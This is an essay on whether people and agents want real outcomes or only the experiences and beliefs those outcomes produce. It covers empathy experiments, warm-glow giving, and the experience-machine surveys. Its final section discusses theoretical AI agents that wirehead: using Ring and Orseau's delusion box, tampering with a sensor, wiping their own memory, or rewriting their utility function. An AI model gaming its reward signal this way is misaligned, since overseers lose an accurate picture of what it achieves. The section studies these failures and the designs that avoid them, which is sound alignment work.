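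The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1981 experiment in which students watched what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. Some had read a questionnaire in which Elaine's values closely matched their own, which tends to increase empathy, while others had read one in which her values were very different. The experimenter then asked whether they would take her place. Some could go home if they refused, but others would have to watch eight more trials. The chance to leave reduced helping only among students who felt little empathy. Those who felt more empathy usually helped even when they could leave.

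A critic might say that these students expected to keep thinking about Elaine, so leaving the room would not have ended their discomfort. Stocks and colleagues (2009) tested this by varying how easily people thought they could put the victim out of mind. Empathy was still associated with helping when people expected to forget easily. However, when Batson's group told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", even those with high empathy tended to leave if they could. This could mean that they were selfish, or that they really cared about Elaine but feared the pain more.

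People might also help others because they would feel guilty if they didn't. Batson and Shaw describe an experiment in which students could volunteer to take electric shocks in another student's place, but only if they first passed a qualifying test. The researchers told some of them that most people failed it. A student who only wanted a clear conscience could then volunteer, make little effort and fail without blame. Students with low empathy performed worse when they thought the test was hard, while those with high empathy performed better, as one would expect if they were trying to spare the other student the shocks.

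The results on sadness are less clear. Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed that empathy makes people sad and that they help in order to cheer themselves up. If so, people who expect something else to cheer them up should have less reason to help. Schaller and Cialdini (1988) claimed some experimental support for this but admitted that it was weak. In two similar experiments by Batson's group, people with high empathy helped anyway.

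Batson's group tested whether people help others in order to feel proud of themselves. They told students that they would be able to save someone from shocks without giving anything up, and then told half of them that they would not get the chance. Some in each half also learned that the threat had gone away by luck. Among students with high empathy, mood improved whenever the other person was safe, whether or not the student had done anything. But a hedonist can suggest that this shared pleasure is what empathic people want.

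### Helping without learning the result

Smith, Keating and Stotland proposed this explanation in 1989 and called the feeling "empathic joy". On their account, people who feel empathy help in order to share the other person's happiness when things improve, so they would have no special reason to help if they were never going to hear what happened. To test this, the researchers varied how much empathy people felt for someone in need and whether helpers would receive feedback on the effect of their help. Helpers who expected no feedback were in a situation close to that of the parent who will not live to see the children prosper.

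People with high empathy helped more than the others, with or without feedback, which is evidence against empathic joy. But a check suggested that part of the experiment had not worked as planned, so Smith and colleagues set that comparison aside. They regrouped the participants by how much more empathy than distress they had reported feeling. Relative empathy then made no difference to helping when participants expected no feedback, which is what the empathic-joy explanation predicts. Batson and Shaw doubted whether subtracting one self-report from another was a valid measure here. They thought the results slightly favoured altruism, but concluded that the question needed more testing. Batson was a party to the dispute, but the caution seems right, because two analyses of the same data had supported opposite conclusions.

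Batson and colleagues tested the empathic-joy explanation further in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991). In their first experiment, they induced high or low empathy in people, then again gave them a chance to help a young woman in need, with or without news of how she got on. The pattern of helping was consistent with altruism but not with empathic joy. This is the empathy experiment most relevant to external goals, because an empathic person who helps without expecting news cannot be doing it for the pleasure of hearing good news.

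In two more experiments, participants had no way to help the person in need. They chose between hearing a second interview with that person and hearing an interview with someone else. Before choosing, they learned that the chance that the person's situation had improved was 20%, 50% or 80%. Someone who wanted to share in good news should have been most eager to listen at 80% and least eager at 20%. People with high empathy chose to hear from the person more often than people with low empathy did, but their interest did not rise steadily with the odds. If anything, there was weak evidence of such a rise among people with low empathy. Listening to an interview helps nobody, so the choice was not itself altruistic. But it is odd behaviour for someone seeking pleasure, because at 20% the news would probably be bad.

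These experiments were small and come from a period whose findings have often failed to replicate. McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) registered their plan in advance, recruited 680 people online and found clear support for the link between empathy and helping. Their study strengthens Batson's premise more than his conclusion, since hedonists also accept that empathy leads to helping and disagree only about why.

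### Caring about the charity and caring about giving

Economists have studied a similar question about donations. In 1989 James Andreoni proposed that donors get something from the act of giving itself, which he called warm glow, as well as from what the charity achieves. In his model a donor's utility depends on three quantities:

utility = u(x, G, g)

Here x is the money the donor keeps, G is the total the charity receives from everyone, and g is the donor's own gift. A pure altruist cares only about x and G, while a donor moved purely by warm glow cares only about x and g. Andreoni called a donor who cares about all three an impure altruist.

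Economists separate concern for G from concern for g by changing what other people give. If someone else's donation does the same good, a pure altruist has less reason to donate and gives less, which economists call crowding-out. A donor who wants to have given something cannot get that from another person's gift.

Crumpler and Grossman, in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving* (2008), tested whether people give even when their gift doesn't change how much a charity receives. Each of 144 participants chose one of ten charities, to which the experimenters promised $10. Each participant also received $10 and could give any of it to the charity (in the last session both amounts were $15). For every dollar a participant gave, the experimenters gave a dollar less, so the charity's total stayed the same. A pure altruist would have kept everything. Among the 102 people who clearly understood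 this rule, 57% gave something, and the average gift was about 20% of the money they received.

There are two reasons to think this overstates warm glow. First, participants who misunderstood the rule could err only by giving too much. When Crumpler and Grossman added a short quiz just before the decision, the share of givers among people who understood fell from 77% to 51%. Second, every gift saved the experimenters money, and they were in the room, so some participants may have given as a favour to them or because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. *An Experimental Investigation of Intrinsic Motivations for Giving* (2011) added a treatment in which people could give to the experimenters themselves. Giving in that treatment is a baseline for Crumpler and Grossman's design, and only giving above it is good evidence of warm glow.

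Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, let donations make a real difference. They paired each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh with a different child whose home had suffered a serious fire. The student could give money for books, a foundation added a fixed amount, and nobody else was buying the child any. Every student made decisions under six budgets, one of which the researchers then carried out. Two of the budgets show how the method works. Suppose that a student gives $20 under the first:

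| | First budget | Second budget, if the student gives $6 less |
|---|---|---|
| Student's money | $46 | $40 |
| Foundation's gift | $4 | $10 |
| Student's gift | $20 | $14 |
| Student keeps | $26 | $26 |
| Spent on the child's books | $24 | $24 |

The second budget moves $6 from the student to the foundation. If the student then gives $6 less, the student keeps the same amount of money and the child gets the same books as under the first budget. A pure altruist will therefore give $6 less, and crowding-out will be 100%. A student who also values giving itself will cut the $20 gift by less than $6.

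When the foundation's gift started at $4, the students reduced their own gifts by 97 cents for each dollar moved from them to the foundation's gift, which is statistically indistinguishable from pure altruism. When it started at $28, they reduced them by 82 cents. Impure altruism explains the difference. A child with few books gains a lot from a few more, but as others provide more, the extra benefit shrinks while the reward of giving remains. The evidence for the drop from 97 to 82 cents is only moderate (p = 0.07). A related comparison, which raised the foundation's gift without taking money from the students, produced a clearer result in the same direction.

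Using all six budgets, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues estimated that warm glow made up about 3% of the average student's generosity. They classified 37 of the 85 students as pure altruists, 33 as impure altruists and 8 as motivated by warm glow alone. Crumpler and Grossman had concluded that warm glow accounts for a substantial part of giving. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Crumpler and Grossman measured what people give when their gift achieves nothing, and Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues found that warm glow matters more when others already give a lot. By their estimate, a student with $40 would give only for warm glow once other people had provided about $62. Most real charities have many donors, which may be why one review found that a dollar of government spending displaces between half a cent and 35 cents of private donations.

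Incomplete crowding-out on its own does not show that a donor has mixed motives. Someone who cares only about warm glow and always gives away 80% of their income will give 80 cents less when a tax takes a dollar from them, because they have less to give. This is why Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues measured crowding-out at two levels.

G and g also do not correspond to external and internal goals. The experiments measure only whether people care about the size of their own gift, not whether giving produces the pleasant feeling that the label "warm glow" suggests. People may care about their own gift because they think they ought to do their share, and whether they have done it is a fact about the world. Conversely, a donor who wants only the comfort of knowing that the child has books will respond to the foundation's gift like a pure altruist, since the foundation's books provide the same comfort.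 Crowding-out can show whether donors mind who pays, but not whether they want the child to have books or only want to believe that the child has them.

### Why a motive evolved and what it is for

Another commenter under Soares's post agreed that altruism exists, but argued that evolution explains it better than natural niceness does. The commenter reasoned that evolution favours whatever spreads genes, so humans are still best understood as maximising an internal counter. But the number of copies of a person's genes is not in that person's head. If people were trying to maximise it, they would have an external goal whose outcome they would mostly never learn.

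Few people try to spread their genes as widely as they can. A taste for sugar probably evolved because sweet foods supplied energy, yet someone who puts sweetener in their coffee wants the sweetness and may be glad to avoid the energy. Similarly, parents may love their children because ancestors who did so left more descendants, but what the parents want is for their children to do well.

In biology, "altruism" means behaviour that lowers an organism's expected number of descendants while raising another's. Sober and Wilson point out that parental care usually isn't altruistic in this sense, because it helps the parent's own line to continue, but it can still come from an ultimate desire for the child's welfare. They also argue that selection would tend to favour such a desire. A parent who cares only about pleasure will look after a sick child only if the illness distresses the parent and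 the parent expects that helping will end the distress. A parent who also cares about the child directly has a reason to act even if one of those conditions fails. The argument is plausible but inconclusive, because natural selection often produces mechanisms that are merely good enough, and strong feelings about one's children might be one of them.

Learning raises the same issue within a single lifetime. A child whose parents praised her whenever she shared may grow up wanting other people to be happy. Piccinini and Schulz (2019) count this desire as altruistic, but not in the classical sense, because it arose through a process that served her own interests. The praise is relevant to what she wants now only if she is still seeking it.

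The commenter who appealed to evolution also explained charity as signalling, since donations advertise spare wealth and people give more when someone is watching. If that is true, having an audience motivates some giving, but it need not be the only motive. In a 1986 study by Fultz and colleagues, students read notes from a lonely newcomer called Janet and could offer to spend time with her. Students who had imagined how Janet felt offered more time than those who had read the notes objectively, even when nobody would know if they refused.

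Someone who favours the signalling theory may reply that people evolved to be generous even in private, because a generous character gives them a good reputation in the long run. This may well explain how people came to be generous, but it is compatible with their caring about Janet. Real concern for others might even be the best signal, since a person who has it doesn't have to fake it.

### Explanations that remain open

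Even so, the experiments do not prove that altruism exists. Fultz and colleagues could hide a student's choice from other people, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people believe God watches them and may punish them for ignoring someone in need. If they also believe that punishment is more likely when they feel sorry for the person, fear of punishment would produce the same results as altruism. Researchers could look for a difference between believers and non-believers, but nobody has explored this explanation systematically.

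Other explanations of helping would count against altruism without supporting hedonism. People may help because they ultimately want to follow a moral principle or some other rule of their culture. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015) suggest that some helping has no goal and comes from habit or evolved dispositions. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-old children will cross a room to pick up a clothespin that an adult has dropped, without prompting or reward, even if they have to leave a new toy. Children this young are unlikely to be managing their reputations, but adults may have rewarded them for helping before.

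Cialdini and colleagues (1997) argued that helpers feel at one with the person they help, which might make helping a kind of self-interest. As evidence, they asked people to choose a pair of overlapping circles to represent the relationship and to say how readily they would call themselves and the other person "we". But people can feel very close to someone without believing that they are that person. A woman of 30 who saves for her old age is providing for herself, because she will be the one who grows old, whereas if she gives the money to a friend just like her, she is providing for somebody else.

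The hardest explanation to rule out is that people help because it comforts them to believe that things have gone well. In 1991, Batson and colleagues withheld news from helpers, which removed the pleasure of hearing that the young woman was better. But a helper could still suppose that she was, more easily than someone who had refused to help. Helping made both the good outcome and the comforting belief more likely, so people who wanted either one had a reason to help.

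## Choices between a real outcome and the belief in it

Batson's experiments could not separate the desire for a good outcome from the desire for the comforting belief in it. Philosophers try to separate them with imaginary choices. They describe two futures that would feel exactly the same to the person choosing but differ in some fact the person will never discover, and ask which one the person prefers.

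If all of someone's goals are internal, the two futures have the same utility for them, and a small bribe should decide their choice. Someone with a goal about the hidden fact will turn down at least some bribes. A single refusal shows that a person has an external goal if they refused for the sake of that fact, but it is hard to find out why someone refused. Accepting a bribe proves much less, because the person may care about the fact but care more about what the money would buy.

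### A dog and a dollar

In Soares's version, the reader lives alone in the woods with a twelve-year-old dog they have raised from a puppy. A psychologist offers them a dollar for permission to shoot the dog. Afterwards, the psychologist will erase their memory of the conversation and alter their perceptions so they go on seeing and stroking the dog as if it had lived. Anyone else who would have seen the dog will see it too, so nobody will think the reader is mad.

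A reader whose goals are all internal should take the deal, since it offers the same experiences plus a dollar, while a reader who wants the dog to live should refuse. Soares writes that most people refuse, but gives no figures.

Some of them may refuse for other reasons. In the story, the reader moved to the woods to escape a regime that Soares calls the Unethical Psychologist Authoritarians, so they might well distrust the psychologist or refuse out of spite. Agreeing would also be horrible until the memory was gone. A minute of that horror would outweigh a dollar, so even someone who cared only about their own feelings might turn the money down. A much larger payment would make up for the horror, but it might also tempt people who do care about the dog.

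A better remedy is to add a sedative that would end the horror as soon as the reader agreed. A reader who was refusing only to escape that feeling could then escape it by agreeing, and would also gain a dollar. A reader who still refused would probably want more than relief. A determined hedonist could say that the instant before the sedative works is already too painful, but that reply resembles the micro-pleasure that Soares's philosophers invented to explain the mother's leap.

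### Two pills

A commenter under *The Domain of Your Utility Function* proposed a choice in which the comforting belief is worth far more than a dollar. Your best friend is dying. If he swallows Pill A, he will recover, but you will never meet him again and will always believe that he died. If you swallow Pill B, he will die, but you will always believe that he recovered and lives somewhere far away, such as another planet, and you will occasionally hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. You cannot use both pills.

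The pills separate fulfilling a desire from satisfying the person who has it.

| | Pill A | Pill B |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to your friend | He recovers | He dies |
| What you believe | He died | He recovered |
| Your desire for his recovery | Fulfilled | Unfulfilled |
| You | Unsatisfied | Satisfied |

Someone who wants only to believe that their friend is well should take Pill B. The commenter expected people to choose Pill A, and thought this showed that they care about their friend's health and not just the state of mind it would produce in them.

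Distress at the moment of choosing explains this case less well than it explained the dog case. To choose Pill A by comparing future experiences, a person would have to expect a moment's guilt over Pill B to be worse than a lifetime of grief after Pill A. A hedonist could say instead that people choose whatever is less painful to think about now. But the experiences that follow Pill B are pleasant, so it is the friend's death that makes Pill B painful to think about. The person feels this pain now, in response to a fact outside any experience they expect to have, which is de Blanc's distinction between the big box and the tiny ones.

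A sense of duty could also lead someone to choose Pill A. That would still be an external goal, because Pill B would hide from them the fact that they had let their friend die. A more serious worry is that people might say "Pill A" just to look loyal, which is easy when they won't have to live with the grief.

Another reader raised and then withdrew the objection that hallucinations indistinguishable from the friend would be just as much a person as he is. Pill B would then replace one person with another. Someone might refuse it to avoid creating a person with such an odd existence, or take it because they thought their friend would survive in some form. The simplest solution is to remove the conversations from the story and leave only the false belief that the friend is alive and well.

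### Killing for money

Another commenter asked whether readers would kill someone for $100 if a drug or hypnosis would then erase the memory and they could never find out what they had done. The commenter predicted that people whose utility function is determined by their perceptions would probably say yes and that others would say no.

The replies suggest the answers would reveal little. One reader thought hardly anyone would say yes, because that would mean caring more about seeming honest than about seeming harmless. Another would distrust the offer, because covering up a murder must cost thousands and the killer's share was suspiciously small. Someone else expected many acquaintances to agree for $100,000, but few for $100. The first commenter then changed the test to be about what people would do rather than what they would say, which improves it, but nobody can run it.

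The two futures also feel different because the killer has to live through the killing before forgetting it, so a squeamish person with only internal goals could refuse $100. A person who refuses because killing is wrong has an external goal, since forgetting a murder does not undo it, but that goal may be to avoid being a murderer, with little concern for the victim.

### Nozick's experience machine

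The best-known choice of this kind, from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, is whether to plug into a machine that simulates experiences. In *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974), neuropsychologists can stimulate a person's brain so that they seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while they float in a tank with electrodes attached. The user chooses two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out briefly to choose the next two. Inside, they believe that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so the user doesn't have to stay out to look after them. Nozick also told readers to disregard the few moments of distress before plugging in, since a lifetime of bliss would follow.

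A person with only internal goals should plug into the experience machine if they believe it will work as promised. Nozick thought people would refuse because they want to do things and be a certain sort of person, not just experience this. He then imagined a "result machine", which would produce in the real world whatever its user would have achieved. A parent who wants their children to prosper might welcome one. Nozick suspected that people would still object to a machine living their lives for them. If he was right, some of their external goals must concern what they themselves do, not only how things turn out.

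A person with external goals could still agree to enter the experience machine. The same parent could put their savings in a trust for the children and then plug in for life. Someone who agrees to enter expects to lose little they care about, or cares more about what they would gain.

In 1989 Nozick returned to the subject with a version in which people plug in for life. He also described a man who is deceived without any machine. The man is proud of his art, his marriage and his children, but the critics only pretend to admire his work, his wife is unfaithful, and his children detest him. He never finds out. Nozick observed that few people would wish such a life on their own children, however pleasant it felt. The man enjoys his success and his family's love because he believes they are real, and he wants them to be real.

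### What people say they would choose

Most people refuse the original offer when researchers ask them. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students (84%) preferred reality to the machine Nozick described in 1974. The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter description in a 2018 study, and 71% of their participants refused, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

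Many people who refuse the machine give reasons that contradict the story. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that about a third of those who chose reality in Weijers's survey rejected something he had told them to assume, such as that the machine would work properly. A further 9% thought it would be depressing to come out every two years, a reason a hedonist could give. Guido Löhr found in 2018 that philosophers were no better at accepting the story as told. Among those who chose reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of other people ignored part of the story or added to it.

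Some answers that researchers attribute to a failure of imagination are still good evidence of external goals. People told Weijers that they had responsibilities to others, and philosophers told Löhr that they could not ignore a husband and son. These answers don't address which life would be better for the person choosing, but they are relevant to whether people want anything besides experiences. For example, someone might refuse to leave their son even for a perfect imitation of him.

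Hindriks and Douven also offered people a pill in place of the machine. The BBC's *'Experience machines'* (2024) explains that this "experience pill" would have a similar effect but let the user stay in the world. Acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill. The increase fits the view that people mind losing touch with the world more than artificial pleasure. But swallowing a pill is much more familiar than floating in a tank, which may explain part of the difference.

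Attachment to particular people seems to matter a great deal in these choices. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), 42% of 140 Americans recruited online thought it would be best for themselves to accept a permanent place in an experience machine. Weijers told another 101 people that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own and would be out of reach whatever they decided. Of these, 68% thought they should accept, although the machine would give them only imitations of the people they had lost. Perhaps many people refuse because they want to stay with their actual family and friends, and not because they value reality in general. But losing everyone also makes ordinary life lonelier, so people who cared only about their feelings would also have more reason to accept.

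### If you were already in the machine

In a 2010 study described in The Chronicle of Higher Education, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the offer by asking about leaving an experience machine rather than entering one. In his scenario, a man comes to your door and explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, because someone plugged your brain into the machine by mistake. You must choose whether to leave or stay. *A Response to The Experience Machine* (Ross, 2022) quotes a version in which anyone who stays will also forget the visit.

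De Brigard's participants were undergraduates who had not studied philosophy, 24 for each version of the story. When they were told nothing about their real lives, 54% chose to leave the machine. When real life meant a maximum security prison in West Virginia, 13% did. When it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did. The groups were so small that the gap between 54% and 50% is one student. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 13% as the result for the reversed machine, but that figure comes only from the prison version.

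In another version, De Brigard warned people that their life outside was not at all like the one they knew, and 59% chose to stay. Basil Smith later gave a similar story to a more varied group in two countries, stressing that they would have to start a new life if they left, and 71% chose to stay.

De Brigard concluded that people prefer whatever life they already have. Psychologists call such a preference status quo bias when it is irrational. It would explain why most people decline to enter the machine, yet many choose to stay when they imagine already being inside. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still holds that such biases, along with risk aversion, may explain the reluctance to plug in, and points out that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. That example supports the argument less than it seems to, because Second Life users interact with other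 real people.

These results weaken the inference that people who refuse the machine value reality, but they don't support hedonism. Someone who seeks only pleasure should leave for Monaco if life there would be more pleasant, but half of the students stayed. People who leave for an unknown reality have no promise of more pleasure either. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, suggests that many people value both pleasure and reality, which would explain why far more stay when the alternative is prison than when it is Monaco. Rowland also repeats Weijers's objection that De Brigard's story does not remove status quo bias, because it makes the machine the status quo.

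Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and will not remember choosing. Of roughly 80 students asked what would be best for Boris, about 55% picked the machine, compared with 16% who would enter Nozick's machine. Weijers tested the changes in stages and found that rewriting the story to remove distractions accounted for about 16 percentage points of the difference, choosing for a stranger for another 12, and the divided life for the last 12. Weijers concluded that answers to the Boris story are not strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter to well-being.

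In this story Boris gains a lot of pleasure by entering the machine, so someone who values reality may still think he should enter it. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said Boris should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box by accident or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

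Rowland did not let people answer that it made no difference which life Boris chose, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a serious mistake. It also points out that people give up nothing by choosing reality in this version, so even a convinced hedonist might choose it in case hedonism is wrong. That is a good objection to treating Rowland's 90% as a measure of how much people value reality. It is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that people's preferences depend on something besides experience, because even a slight preference for reality would support that claim. Only one of the 73 people wrote that the choice made no difference, and most wrote that reality matters in itself.

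All of these results are answers to a questionnaire, and people often misjudge why they choose as they do. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many people want more than experiences, but they cannot show exactly how many, or what those people would give up for it.

### What people want and what is good for them

Weijers and Rowland asked what Boris should do "for himself", whereas Soares asked what readers would do about the dog. The question about Boris concerns well-being. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, by Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, describes well-being as what makes a life good for the person who lives it, whether or not that life is morally good. The claim that people want more than experiences is different from the claim that facts they never experience can make their lives go better or worse.

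Many philosophers deny the claim about well-being and accept the experience requirement, which holds that nothing can be good or bad for a person unless it affects their experience. On this view, winning a Nobel Prize improves a scientist's life only through effects such as the pleasure it brings. If the scientist never heard the news, the prize would do them no good.

Nozick rejected the experience requirement because he held that contact with reality is important whether or not anyone wants it, and that people want it because it is important. Surveys alone cannot establish that it is important, since most people might want something that is not good for them. But people's preferences are direct evidence on the narrower question of what they want.

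Ordinary judgements about well-being are mixed. *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* reports an experiment in which the philosopher Dan Haybron told people about a man who thought everything was going well when his life was going catastrophically badly. People judged that he was happy but lacked well-being. Kneer and Haybron (2024) later found, in *Happiness and well-being*, that people's use of "happy", "doing well" and "good life" all depended far more on a person's state of mind than on external conditions. Weijers has noticed that people without training in philosophy often contradict themselves. They may give one answer when he asks whether an event they never experience can make their lives go worse, and the opposite when he asks about an insult behind their backs.

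Even if Kneer and Haybron's results mean that most people accept the experience requirement, those people can still have external goals. Someone may think that a deceived friend is doing well and still want to tell them the truth. Someone who takes Pill A may agree that Pill B would give them the better life. People can knowingly give up some of their own good for something they want more, which would be impossible if fulfilling a desire automatically made a person's life better.

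Parfit's example of a sick stranger supports the same point. Parfit meets the stranger on a train and wants the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never hears of it. It is hard to believe that the recovery improves Parfit's life. That is no reason to doubt that he wanted it, since he may have wanted it for the stranger's sake, without expecting to gain anything.

The case of the stranger does not prove the experience requirement either, because a person can accept that some fulfilled desires bring no benefit and still deny that only experience matters. Parfit also considered a narrower theory, on which a fulfilled desire benefits someone only if it is about their own life. On that theory, the stranger's recovery does not benefit Parfit, but a wife's undetected affair can still make her husband's life worse, because his desire for a faithful marriage is about his own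 life.

Harm after death raises the question more clearly, since the dead will never find out. Suppose the parent's trust collapses ten years after the funeral and the children end up poor. The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that everything good or bad lies in sensation and that the dead have none, which implies that the collapse cannot harm the parent. Some philosophers reply that the collapse harms the parent as they were when alive, by making it true all along that their efforts for the children would fail. Others find it strange that an event after a life is over could affect how well that life went.

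Both sides can agree that the parent's desire for the children to prosper went unfulfilled. They disagree about whether this was bad for the parent as well as for the children. A parent who follows Epicurus can therefore carefully set up a trust for their children while believing that nothing that happens after the parent's death could be bad for the parent.

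## Agents that value observations and agents that value states of the world

Someone who chooses Pill A, so that their friend recovers while they grieve, ranks two futures by a fact they will never learn. Computer scientists can use mathematical models of agents to write down such a ranking and compare it with one based only on experience. These models can supply a coherent design for an agent with an external goal, and they show exactly where its choices would differ from those of an agent with an internal goal, but they are not theories of human motives.

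### What a utility function can depend on

In these models, time passes in steps. At each step the agent takes an action, *a*, and then receives an observation, *o*. For a person, observations would include pleasure and pain as well as sights and sounds. The history, *h*, is the full sequence of actions and observations so far:

h = a₁ o₁ a₂ o₂ … aₜ oₜ

The state, *s*, also covers what the agent cannot observe. A utility function can depend on any of these, and each choice gives its own version of the expected-utility rule:

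| Utility depends on | Expected utility of a plan |
|---|---|
| The sequence of observations, o | sum over o of P(o given the plan) × u(o) |
| The history, h | sum over h of P(h given the plan) × u(h) |
| The state, s | sum over s of P(s given the plan) × u(s) |

As before, the agent chooses the plan with the highest total, and every sum uses only the agent's own predictions. The first row is what de Blanc called perception-determined utility. The second row differs only by including the agent's own actions, but this difference matters a great deal.

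### The delusion box

An agent that values only its observations has a reason to change them directly if it can. Ring and Orseau studied this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) with an imaginary device they called a delusion box. It sits between the agent and the rest of the world and can rewrite each observation before the agent receives it. The agent programs the box as part of its action, and until it does, the box passes every observation through unchanged.

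Their simplest case is a reward seeker. Each observation contains a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent's utility at each step is that reward. The agent is not sure that the box exists, and gives it a probability of P. If the box does exist, the agent could still ignore it and earn an average reward of r by ordinary work, where r is less than 1. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates Ring and Orseau's argument as two bounds:

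value with the box ≥ P × 1

value without the box ≤ r × P + 1 × (1 − P)

The first bound holds because a working box can supply the maximum reward at every step, and if there is no box the agent gets at worst nothing. The second gives ordinary work the benefit of the doubt, by supposing that in a world without a box it would earn the maximum. The agent will certainly use the box once the first bound exceeds the second:

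P > rP + 1 − P

P(2 − r) > 1

P > 1/(2 − r)

If ordinary work earns 0.8, the threshold is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. An agent that is 90% sure of the box expects at least 0.9 from using it and at most 0.82 from working. At 80%, the bounds are 0.8 and 0.84, so they don't determine what the agent will do. If work earns more, the threshold rises, to about 0.99 when work earns 0.99, but never to 1. Since the agent can become more and more certain of the box by exploring, it will eventually pass any threshold below 1.

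Ring and Orseau found that two other agents would use the box. One seeks a goal that it recognises from its observations, and halves the value of success for every step of delay. If it needs ten steps to reach the goal and three to fake the observations, it will use the box as soon as it thinks the chance that the box exists is more than 1 in 128. The other agent wants to predict its observations, so it programs the box to produce predictable ones. Both agents replace what they would have seen of the world. Ring and Orseau thought this was closer to human drug use than the reward seeker's behaviour was, because the reward seeker can change its reward and leave the rest of its view intact.

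A fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, does not keep using the box. It gains most from observations that rule out its hypotheses about the world, and it learns nothing from a signal it wrote itself. So an agent can avoid delusion without wanting anything in particular to happen outside it. Someone who turns down Nozick's experience machine purely out of curiosity would be in a similar position.

Ring and Orseau presented these results as arguments, not full proofs. The results apply to agents whose utility depends on what they observe or on how well they predict it, and leave open what agents with other utility functions would do.

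### Ten stamps or a reading of 1,000

Soares's trials could not distinguish a robot that wants stamps from one that wants only a high reading from its inventory sensor, but a different choice can. Suppose the robot's inventory is empty and its sensor is accurate. The robot can try to buy stamps, with a 90% chance of getting 10 and a 10% chance of getting none, or it can tamper with the sensor, which will then read 1,000 while the inventory stays empty.

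If the robot values readings, buying scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 and tampering scores 1,000, so it tampers. Researchers call this wireheading, which means raising the signal meant to report success without achieving it. If the robot values stamps, buying still scores 9 but tampering scores 0, because its model predicts an empty inventory. It can predict the reading of 1,000 just as well as the first robot, but it gives that reading no weight.

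A designer who wants an agent that values states of the world can accidentally build one that values its own observations. *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* (JGWeissman, 2010) describes an agent with a routine that calculates the utility of the world from whatever the agent currently knows. If the agent is told to choose the action after which this routine will return the highest number, it will prefer an action that leaves it falsely believing the world is wonderful to one that makes a real but smaller improvement. JGWeissman's remedy is to apply the routine now to the world that each action is expected to produce. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposes a similar change for agents that learn from reward. The agent applies a utility function directly to each possible future instead of predicting how much reward it will receive.

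Both agents plan by predicting futures with their present model. The faulty agent judges each future by what its future self will think, while the corrected agent judges it by what the world will be like. This restates de Blanc's distinction between the big box and the tiny ones as an instruction for a programmer.

### Adding a memory wipe

A third robot, which wants to believe that it has many stamps, complicates JGWeissman's story. If it tampers with the sensor, it will remember having done so. When it sees the reading of 1,000, it will conclude that the reading is false and that it has no stamps, so this robot buys stamps too.

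The result is general. If an agent remembers its whole history and revises its beliefs by the rules of probability, then the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later equals what it believes now:

average over h of E[stamps given h] = E[stamps]

Here E stands for expected value, the average weighted by probability. A plan that raises the left side must raise the right side by the same amount, so an agent that wants the belief and cannot fool itself has to pursue the stamps. This holds only if the agent values a belief at exactly the number of stamps it estimates. An agent that also disliked uncertainty might give up a stamp to find out how many it had, while a robot that wanted only stamps would never do so just to learn the count. Otherwise the two robots behave alike, the same problem that arose in Batson's experiments.

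If tampering also erases the robot's memory of having tampered, the robot will wake up, see a reading of 1,000 and have no reason to doubt it.

| What the robot values | Buy stamps | Tamper and remember | Tamper and forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor reading | 9 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Its later belief about stamps | 9 | 0 | 1,000 |
| The stamps | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Only the robot that values stamps buys them in every case. It uses its present model to predict that the tampering and the wipe would leave it contented but with an empty inventory, so it buys stamps instead. Soares's offer to shoot the reader's dog and the commenter's Pill B also involve altering what a person remembers or believes. Without that alteration, a person who wanted only the comforting belief would still have reason to protect the dog.

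Memory wipes are an extreme case of ordinary forgetting and false memory. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) points out that theoretical agents usually have a perfect record of their past, whereas a real agent's memory is part of the world, which can alter it. Someone who deliberately avoids looking closely at a friend's symptoms, and then forgets having done so, is slowly tampering with the sensor.

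### When the agent's values will change

An action can change what an agent wants as well as what it believes. For example, a stamp-collecting robot might be able to rewrite its own utility function so that an empty inventory scores 1,000. It should do this at once if it ranks futures by the score it will assign at the time, but if it ranks them by its current function, the rewrite has no value because it brings in no stamps.

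Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives a human example. He explains that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he predicts, from his model of the world, that addiction would stop him valuing his health and his relations with his wife and other people close to him. He judges that outcome bad by his present values, not by those of the addict he would become, who might not mind it. Introspection is weak evidence about why somebody refrains from a drug, but his account describes a motive that a person could have.

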